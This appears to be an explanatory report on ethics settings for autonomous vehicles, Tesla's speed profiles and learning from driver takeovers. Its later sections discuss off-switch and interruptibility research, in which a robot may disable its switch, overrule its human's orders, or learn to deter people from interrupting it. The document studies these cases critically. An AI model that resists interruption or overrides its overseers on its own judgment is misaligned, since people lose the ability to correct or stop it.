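The argument assumes that everyone is equally likely to travel alone. Someone who commutes alone every day would be the one killed in every such encounter with a car carrying two people if all cars minimised deaths, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. She would have good reason to vote against the mandatory setting. Gogoll and Müller could reply that she sometimes travels with others, and has friends and children who do. This is true of most people, so the mandatory setting is in most people's interest, but not everyone's.

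### Would people choose selfishly?

Some evidence suggests that people would make Johanna's choice. In American surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues published in 2016, three-quarters of participants said driverless cars should minimise the number of victims, but few wanted to buy such a car.

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) found less selfishness when they asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan which ethical setting they would buy.

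| Setting | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 46% | 25% |
| Save pedestrians | 23% | 57% |
| Save the car's occupants | 23% | 16% |
| Save occupants, if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40% |
| Save pedestrians, if a young relative often walked | 50% | 74% |

Only a minority put the car's occupants first. When people imagined a young relative riding in the car, that share more than doubled in both countries and became a majority in the UK. Favouring family may therefore be a bigger problem for Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting than selfishness. In their example, if 23% of people chose to protect their own car's occupants and the rest minimised deaths, the average would be about 1.1 deaths. At 57%, it would be about 1.3. Letting people choose would still cause extra deaths, but the average would be lower than the 1.5 assumed in their argument. However, the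 respondents were online volunteers answering a hypothetical question, and people may give more selfless answers in a survey than they would act on.

A mandatory setting could also put people off buying the cars. Of the British respondents, 77% were likely to buy a car with at least one of the three settings, but only 47% were likely to buy one if every car had to protect its occupants. Takaguchi and colleagues call this a potential "utility paradox", because a rule designed to save lives in crashes could keep people in more dangerous cars.

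The effect on deaths could be large. Suppose 100 people would die if everyone drove by hand, and driverless cars prevent 90% of those deaths, roughly what the respondents were told to imagine. If 47% of people switch, about 58 people die. If 77% switch, about 31 die, and even if selfish settings increased deaths in driverless cars by half, the total would be about 35.

But people may care about the setting mainly when a researcher asks about it. Waymo's passengers already ride without knowing how the car weighs their lives against a pedestrian's. A mandatory setting that nobody advertised might put off far fewer buyers than the survey suggests.

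### Choice within limits

Soltanzadeh and colleagues defend customisable settings by comparing road traffic to other systems that sometimes fail. Engineers try to prevent failures, but they also have to decide what to protect when prevention doesn't work, as governments do when planning for bushfires. An ethics setting lets people make that decision in advance instead of leaving it to an algorithm whose choices may look random. Soltanzadeh and colleagues call this resilience, and also argue that settings narrow the gap in responsibility because a person has exercised some control over the outcome.

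The resilience argument shows that *somebody* should decide in advance, but that could be a government rather than the owner. Soltanzadeh and colleagues favour the owner on grounds of autonomy, arguing that people should be able to make decisions that affect their lives. But the setting affects pedestrians' lives too, and they have no say in it. Letting owners choose could also narrow the responsibility gap unfairly, if an owner who taps through a menu on the day she buys the car is blamed for a crash five years later.

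They do accept limits on the owner's choice. Regulators could forbid settings that discriminate by race or gender, just as they require seat belts. The philosopher Paul Formosa goes further and proposes a hybrid in which the law sets a default that users can change only within limits. He draws on research into choice architecture, which is how the presentation of options affects what people choose. People often keep a default, so this could secure most of the benefit of a mandatory setting without forcing it on those who object. If 80% of people kept a default of minimising deaths and the rest all chose selfishly, the average in Gogoll and Müller's example would be 1.1 deaths.

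*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020), from the University of Sheffield, proposes that the owner choose one of six ethical theories on a screen: utilitarianism, two versions of duty-based ethics, distributive justice, altruism or egoism. Each theory ranks eight concerns about harm to oneself and others differently. The car uses the owner's choice only when it cannot avoid a collision. It then checks each possible manoeuvre against the owner's preferences and a stored list of legal requirements, and picks the one that satisfies the most constraints.

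That last step undermines the promise to keep preferences within the law. If the software only counts how many constraints each manoeuvre meets, it could choose one that meets five preferences and breaks one law over a lawful one that meets only three preferences. The software should discard illegal manoeuvres first and use the owner's preferences to choose among the rest.

Owners may also not understand what they are choosing. Few people who picked "justice" from a menu would realise that it could double the expected number of deaths. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, a car can drive on, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A utilitarian car drives on, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 instead of 1.8. A car that follows a version of John Rawls's theory of justice swerves, because that minimises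 the risk to whoever is worst off. Someone who did not know which of the four people she would be should prefer the utilitarian car, because her chance of dying would be 22.5% instead of 45%.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings. A car can do without a special rule for choosing victims, for instance by always braking in its lane. But someone still has to choose the weights that determine how much room its planner leaves a cyclist.

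### Which rules people would let a vehicle break

If the law is to limit owners' choices, it matters which departures from the rules other people would tolerate. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,502 responses to a British online survey about a self-driving city bus. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10.

| Statement about the bus | Average agreement |
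|---|---|
| It should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.7 |
| It should break the rules to avoid a collision | 7.3 |
| It should avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even at some risk to passengers | 7.0 |
| It should put its passengers first if it can't avoid hitting another vehicle | 5.2 |
| It may take more risks to make up for lost time | 3.4 |

The example for the first statement was a bus crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist doing 14 mph. The Highway Code allows this only if the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less, so the bus would break the law by a small margin. The respondents were stricter than the specialists in the Delft interviews, several of whom wanted the car to cross a double line to overtake. One reason may be that the respondents were told the manoeuvre broke the rules, while the specialists saw a video of an empty road.

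Reed and colleagues also held two workshops with 15 people in total, who were stricter still. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let an emergency vehicle pass, but in the workshop that discussed an ambulance stuck behind the bus, most participants thought the bus should not enter a crossing on a red light to make way. However, people seem to support a simple rule until they imagine being stuck because of it. One participant who wanted the bus to obey the law realised that it would never move if a traffic light stuck on red. Others thought that a bus has to edge out at a busy junction or it will wait there for ever.

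Neither group represents the British public, since most respondents came through Facebook. A bus also differs from a private car because nobody on board chose how it drives. Still, the low score for making up lost time suggests that people may not accept any setting that lets an owner save time by putting others at risk.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

No carmaker is known to sell an ethical knob, but Tesla sells something similar. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, a Level 2 system, has five speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, which affect how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla says Mad Max offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next profile down, Hurry. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*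 reports that a mode of that name appeared in testing in 2018 and that Tesla removed it after a public outcry.

Owners could once set a maximum speed as well. Tesla removed that control with version 14 in 2025, and its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated in August 2026 that the control would not return. 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) reports that he considers it an "anti-pattern", a bad design habit, and wants the car to adapt to its driver's preferences instead. Some owners find the Standard profile too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the speed limit, and the profiles can change with each software update. Some say they often switch the system off because of its speed, an override that a speed setting could have made unnecessary.

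The owner still pays the speeding tickets. When NHTSA asked Tesla about Mad Max in October 2025, the agency said that the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). That is the legal position at Level 2, but without a speed control, the owner can't tell the car in advance not to speed and can only correct it when it does. An owner who chooses Standard also can't know how fast it will drive after an update.

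NHTSA had already opened its investigation into traffic violations by cars using the software, based on 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that two extensions moved the company's deadline for handing over crash data from 19 January to 9 March 2026. In October, the agency was also reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. If a robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel, NHTSA can't say that the driver is responsible, as it did about Mad Max.

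In Europe, campaigners want regulators to block such functions before approving the system across the EU. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that a Belgian road safety group tested the system around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones. In September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) asked the European Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. It argues that one of them, a speed offset, breaches UN and EU rules. An offset sets the car's speed a chosen margin above or below the limit, so a positive offset amounts to an instruction to break the law.

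### When a driving style is an ethics setting

A driving profile that makes a car go faster can put pedestrians at greater risk, though Tesla presents its profiles as a matter of taste. Driving at 40 km/h instead of 30 km/h saves the owner 30 seconds per kilometre. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 8 m/s², the car stops after 8.5 metres from 30 km/h, but from 40 km/h it hits the child at about 26 km/h.

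If a car's planner uses weighted penalties, a "hurry" profile might triple the penalty for each second of delay and leave the other weights alone. The car would then treat a collision as only a third as bad relative to lost time. That makes the profile a kind of ethical knob, although the menu mentions only speed. Tesla's software is largely a trained network and may have no such weights, but a profile that makes the car drive faster past a child has much the same effect.

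A style setting is therefore also an ethics setting if it changes the risk to people who didn't choose it, as the gap left for a cyclist does. Gentler braking on an empty road affects only comfort. Human drivers already make such choices, and the law lets them drive briskly or slowly within limits. The earlier proposal for "ethical goal functions" would likewise allow "sporty" and "comfortable" modes within bounds set by public authorities. Unlike a single driver's choice, however, one engineer's definition of "hurry" can apply to every car that uses the profile.

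Owners should be free to choose settings that reduce the risk to others, such as a wider gap, as long as the car doesn't create new dangers by crawling along a motorway. They should be able to choose settings that increase the risk to others only within the limits the law sets for human drivers, which rule out speeding past a school. An approval authority could enforce this by testing every settings profile in the same school zone and behind the same cyclist, and repeating the tests whenever an update changes how the car drives under a profile.

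## What the vehicle should learn when a human overrides it

Tesla's head of AI wants cars to adapt to their drivers' preferences instead of offering a speed control. A driver's overrides are the obvious evidence of those preferences, but a log records only what the car was about to do and what she did instead, not why she did it. If she presses the accelerator behind a cyclist, the car may have been waiting for no good reason, but she may also be late, prefer a faster ride or have misjudged the gap.

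### Why people take over

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some took over because they expected the car to fail, or because it had steered into a bus lane. Others were in a hurry, enjoyed driving, had an uncomfortable passenger or felt embarrassed in front of other drivers. Embarrassment is especially hard to interpret because a car that waits properly at a junction can embarrass its driver when people behind hoot. Software trained to prevent such takeovers would learn to pull out too early.

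Companies can ask drivers why they intervened. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* describes a prompt, introduced in April 2026, that stays on the screen until the driver chooses "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note. Some drivers tap any option to clear the screen. Even an honest answer may not help much, since "Preference" covers both drivers who want to give cyclists more room and drivers who want to give them less.

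Drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to how the car is driving. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. After they removed unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light anyway, 6,206 remained. A company that trained its software on the raw logs would treat thousands of ordinary maneuvers as corrections.

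### Copying the correction

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to imitate it. *DTCCL* (2025), a study of automated buses, gives the standard formula:

L = average of ‖π(s) − a‖²

Here s is the situation, a is what the human did and π(s) is what the software would do. If the driver braked at 4 m/s² and the software would have braked at 1, the squared error is 9, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

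Copying the driver works badly if the driver reacted late. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. Braking takes time to work, so this doesn't mean the drivers made matters worse. But software that copies their response learns to start braking when they did, which may have been too late.

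In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this with 11,162 takeovers from cars in three Chinese cities. They shifted each human manoeuvre earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and added variations on the car's own plans in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A second network scored all these paths. It had learned from ordinary driving what a good path looks like, and from the six seconds before each takeover what tends to make people intervene. If an alternative scored clearly better than the path the car had followed in those six seconds, the driving software was trained on the alternative.

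They tested each version in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers. The table shows the percentage that each completed successfully.

| Software | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Left turn across traffic | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on takeovers | 70.9 | 86.9 | 42.6 | 40.8 |
| Copying the drivers | 75.3 | 84.9 | 63.8 | 38.8 |
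| Learning from corrected paths | 81.6 | 92.7 | 72.3 | 51.0 |

Copying helped overall but made the software slightly worse in two of these situations. With the corrected paths, the software improved in all of them, though the car still failed in almost half the scenes with an obstacle and oncoming traffic. The other vehicles in the simulation followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. The checks Ren and colleagues describe are mainly for collisions, so they might not reveal that a car had also learned to cross solid lines.

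Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also train on the moments before a takeover. Their model describes its next action in words before driving, so they label the second before a takeover with a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". The model scored 89.72 on a simulated driving test, 4.93 points more than SimLingo, and its average time to collision was 11.76% longer. The "expert" that took over was a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the simulation. Unlike a human driver, it never took over because it was in a hurry, so the result shows what software can learn from good corrections but doesn't test whether it can recognise bad ones.

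### Inferring the reason

An intervention can also be treated as a comparison between the human's action and the car's. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) assumes that the human's action was better, both at that moment and in the situations the car was about to enter. The car learns more from each takeover this way, but nobody observed what the human would have done in those later situations. *CoReVLA* (2025) uses similar comparisons, collected from people who take over in an immersive simulator. *TakeAD* (2025) repeats the process over five rounds because each new version of the software makes different mistakes.

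Comparisons still don't explain why the human's action was better. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a reason in the traffic, using 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. The method checks whether any nearby road user did something that was rare in the software's training, such as a cyclist suddenly speeding up. If so, it trains the software on variations of that event. If not, it classes the takeover as "casual" and ignores it.

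Software trained this way passed 82% of simulated tests in which people rushed across the road and 81% of those in which a car cut in, compared with 55% and 58% for software trained on the raw logs. When the researchers randomly picked the moment at which the trouble began, the car became so cautious that it got stuck in 39% of the scenes with people rushing across the road. The filter correctly dismissed 92.5% of its "casual" examples, but these were frames of normal driving in which nobody had taken over, so real overrides made on a whim may be harder to recognise.

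The filter would also discard some of the most valuable corrections. When the owner who wants a wider gap nudges her car away from a cyclist who is riding normally, the method detects nothing unusual. It therefore classes her correction as casual, although it concerns how the car behaves around other people.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the weights behind a person's choices, could take a driver's correction into account. In the example of the lorry beside a solid line, the car crossed the line once it expected to wait more than 60 seconds on a clear road, or more than 550 seconds at a blind bend. Suppose a driver takes over on the clear road and passes the lorry when the car expects a wait of only 25 seconds. More than one set of weights could explain her choice.

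| Possible explanation | What the software would change | Wait before crossing at the blind bend |
|---|---|---|
| She is impatient | Each second of delay costs 2.4 instead of 1 | 229 s |
| She cares less about the line | Crossing costs 15 instead of 50 | 515 s |
| She saw the lorry's driver fetch a sofa | Its prediction of the wait | 550 s |
| She made a mistake | Nothing | 550 s |

All four explanations fit what she did, but if the vehicle accepted the first, it would wait less than half as long at a bend where crossing has a one in 20 chance of causing a crash. Further takeovers can help distinguish them. If she also speeds up behind slow cars where there is no line, she is probably impatient. A thousand takeovers by other drivers in a hurry would not help, because the vehicle would only learn more precisely how much drivers in a hurry dislike waiting.

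### The off-switch game

So far the car has let people override it and then learned from the result. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine that is trying to serve a person has any reason to let her stop it. In their model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and give the human a chance to switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The human knows, and is at least roughly rational, so she is more likely to press the switch when the action would be bad for her.

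Suppose a car can either cross a solid line or stay put. Crossing is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and staying put is worth 0.

acting alone = (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4

deferring to a perfect judge = (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

The judge adds 4 points by preventing the bad crossings. If she errs with probability e, she blocks some good crossings and allows some bad ones:

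deferring = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Deferring to the human is worth 8 − 12e, where e is the probability that the human is wrong, and acting alone is worth 4, so deferring is better only if e is below one-third. Deferring is worth 6.8 if the human is wrong one time in ten, but only 2 if the human is wrong half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. For imperfect humans, they assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the human wrongly blocks 27% of good crossings but wrongly allows only 12% of bad ones, deferring is worth about 5.4. Their example of a human whose judgment is too poor to rely on is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car, and they think it would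 be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

The car's uncertainty matters as much as the human's skill. If the car is 99% sure that crossing is good, it estimates that acting alone is worth 9.7 points, and deferring is better only if the human errs less than 2% of the time. That threshold is reasonable if the car's confidence is justified. But if crossing is good only 60% of the time, acting alone loses 2 points on average, while deferring to a human who is wrong 10% of the time gains 4.6. The car would still act alone, because its calculation uses the 99%.

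*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If the human is not fully rational, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But too much uncertainty makes the robot too inefficient to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out. For example, few people would want to ride in a car that asked them about every lane change, even though asking would keep it safe from this overconfidence.

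The game does not deduct points for time spent waiting for an answer. With a judge who is wrong one time in ten, deferring gains 2.8 points over acting alone, so if the delay loses more than that, acting alone is better. A car stopped behind a lorry has time to wait, but for a car travelling at 100 km/h, the situation may have changed before anybody answers.

It also leaves out everyone except the human with the switch. Suppose the bad crossing still loses 20 points in total, but an oncoming motorcyclist bears the loss and the passenger saves time whether the crossing is good or bad. A perfectly rational passenger who considers only herself will approve every crossing. Deferring to her is then worth 4, the same as acting alone, because the vehicle learns nothing about the danger from her approval. The case for deference therefore depends on the human caring about the people at risk as well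 as judging the risk accurately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The game has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

### How much obedience is worth

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot orders over many rounds. The human and the robot again want the same thing, but only the human knows how much she values each feature of an outcome, and some of her orders are mistakes. An obedient robot carries out every order, while a learning robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does what would be best under that estimate, even if her latest order was different.

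A robot that learns from a person's orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys her, if its model of her is right. It does better if she makes mistakes, but only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the learning robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. With a more erratic human, it took longer to learn but eventually had a larger advantage over the obedient robot.

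A vehicle that learns a driver's preferences can wrongly overrule her if its model lacks a feature she cares about. Suppose she always slows down for puddles beside bus stops to avoid soaking the people waiting. If the software can't represent splashing, it will treat her braking as a random mistake. The more it learns about her other preferences, the more confidently it will overrule her. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model is missing features disobeys too often and can do worse than one that simply obeys. Extra, irrelevant features do much less harm and make the robot more obedient.

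Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot start with a period of complete obedience, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, while it checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain each order. If too many orders have no such explanation, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. This rule is good when someone slows her car down but bad when she tells it to go, since one of the ten orders it must obey could come at a blind bend. The rule also assumes that only the human's preferences count, so a car should apply it only within limits that protect other people.

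### Learning to avoid interruptions

A car that keeps learning on the road may also learn to prevent people from interrupting it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the car behind, unable to pass. Both cars receive a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for getting too close to the car in front.

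Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But when Bob's car is very close behind, Adam doesn't brake because he is afraid of being hit. Bob's car gradually learns that following closely makes trips faster, and that the extra speed outweighs the small penalty. One day there is snow on the road and Adam's car is going too fast for the bends, but he is afraid to use the brake even though it still works.

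No one programmed either car to resist its driver. Bob never interrupted his own car, but it still learned from what Adam did. Adam could exploit this by braking in a pattern that taught Bob's car to drive dangerously.

The proposed remedy is to signal every car whenever a person interrupts any of them, and to leave those moments out of the cars' training data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that how the cars learn then no longer depends on the interruptions. A company could do this fairly easily within its own fleet, because it logs who was driving. It would be harder if Adam's car came from another manufacturer, because Bob's car would detect only the brake lights.

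The proof covers software that stores a value for every possible situation in a table. Modern driving software uses neural networks, which El Mhamdi and colleagues left to future work. They also warn that deleting data can itself create bias. If drivers take over before every icy bridge, deleting those moments leaves the software with no data on icy bridges.

A company can combine this remedy with the methods that treat takeovers as its most valuable data, although the two seem to conflict. It can keep the driver's manoeuvre as an example of what to do on an icy bridge, but never penalise the car for the takeover itself. A car penalised for every takeover can avoid the penalty by driving better, but also by making its driver, or the driver in front, afraid to intervene.

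### What repeated overrides should not change

Overrides come only from people who can reach the controls. A cyclist who thinks a car passed too close can't steer it away, so training a car only on its occupants' overrides would leave out other road users' views. Researchers can ask for those views directly. In *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, Fox and Ludvig (2024) had 124 people judge how a simulated car behaved towards pedestrians, and repeatedly adjusted its rewards to match their judgements. Companies could use such ratings to check what their software has learned from drivers.

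However, ratings are not enough to protect someone who could die. Takeovers should never reduce the minimum gap for cyclists, raise the maximum risk the car may impose on others, or weaken a duty such as stopping for a school bus. They also should not teach the car to distinguish between victims by age or sex. The controls need protection too. If a driver often knocks the wheel by accident, software that adapts to her might require a firmer pull before giving up control, and then fail to respond when she swerves to avoid a ladder.

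A car can safely learn its owner's comfort preferences, such as how early she likes to change lanes before an exit. Habits that affect other people's safety need the same limits as the owner's settings. Suppose the minimum gap for passing a cyclist is 1.5 metres. If the owner keeps steering out to two metres, the car should learn to leave two metres wherever there is room, but if she keeps steering in to one metre, it should still leave 1.5.

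Engineers have to keep safety limits out of the part of the software that learns. Ren and colleagues retrained only the parts of their network that propose and select paths, and froze the rest. This protects the car's ability to recognise a cyclist, but the retrained parts still affect how much room the car leaves. A separate checker that enforces a fixed minimum gap would be more reliable. Personal preferences can be stored separately, like the driver profiles described in *LLMs in the Loop*, a survey of driver-assistance systems that use language models. One owner's impatience then doesn't affect anyone else's car, and the company can delete a profile without retraining the software.

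Slow drift is harder to notice than a sudden change. Suppose a company approves an update as long as it reduces the average gap left for cyclists by no more than 2% from the previous version. After 20 updates, a gap of 1.5 metres could have shrunk to one metre, even though every update passed. Gao and colleagues limit drift by drawing 80% of their training samples from the original data and penalising departures from a reference version. But the reference comes from the latest round of training, so small changes can still add up. The company should compare every update with a fixed standard.

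That standard has to measure the right aspects of driving. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* warns that more training data does not always improve a driving policy, and proposes a method designed to prevent further training from making performance worse. But if "performance" means only speed and collisions, the score could stay the same while the car passed cyclists a little closer every month.

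Repeated overrides are a good way to find fixed limits that are wrong. If hundreds of drivers take over at the same solid line, the map may be out of date, or the engineers may have left out an exception that the law allows. The company should then send someone to look at the road. If the limit is wrong, an engineer can change it, test the change and record who approved it. Otherwise, the car should keep waiting there, however many drivers take over.
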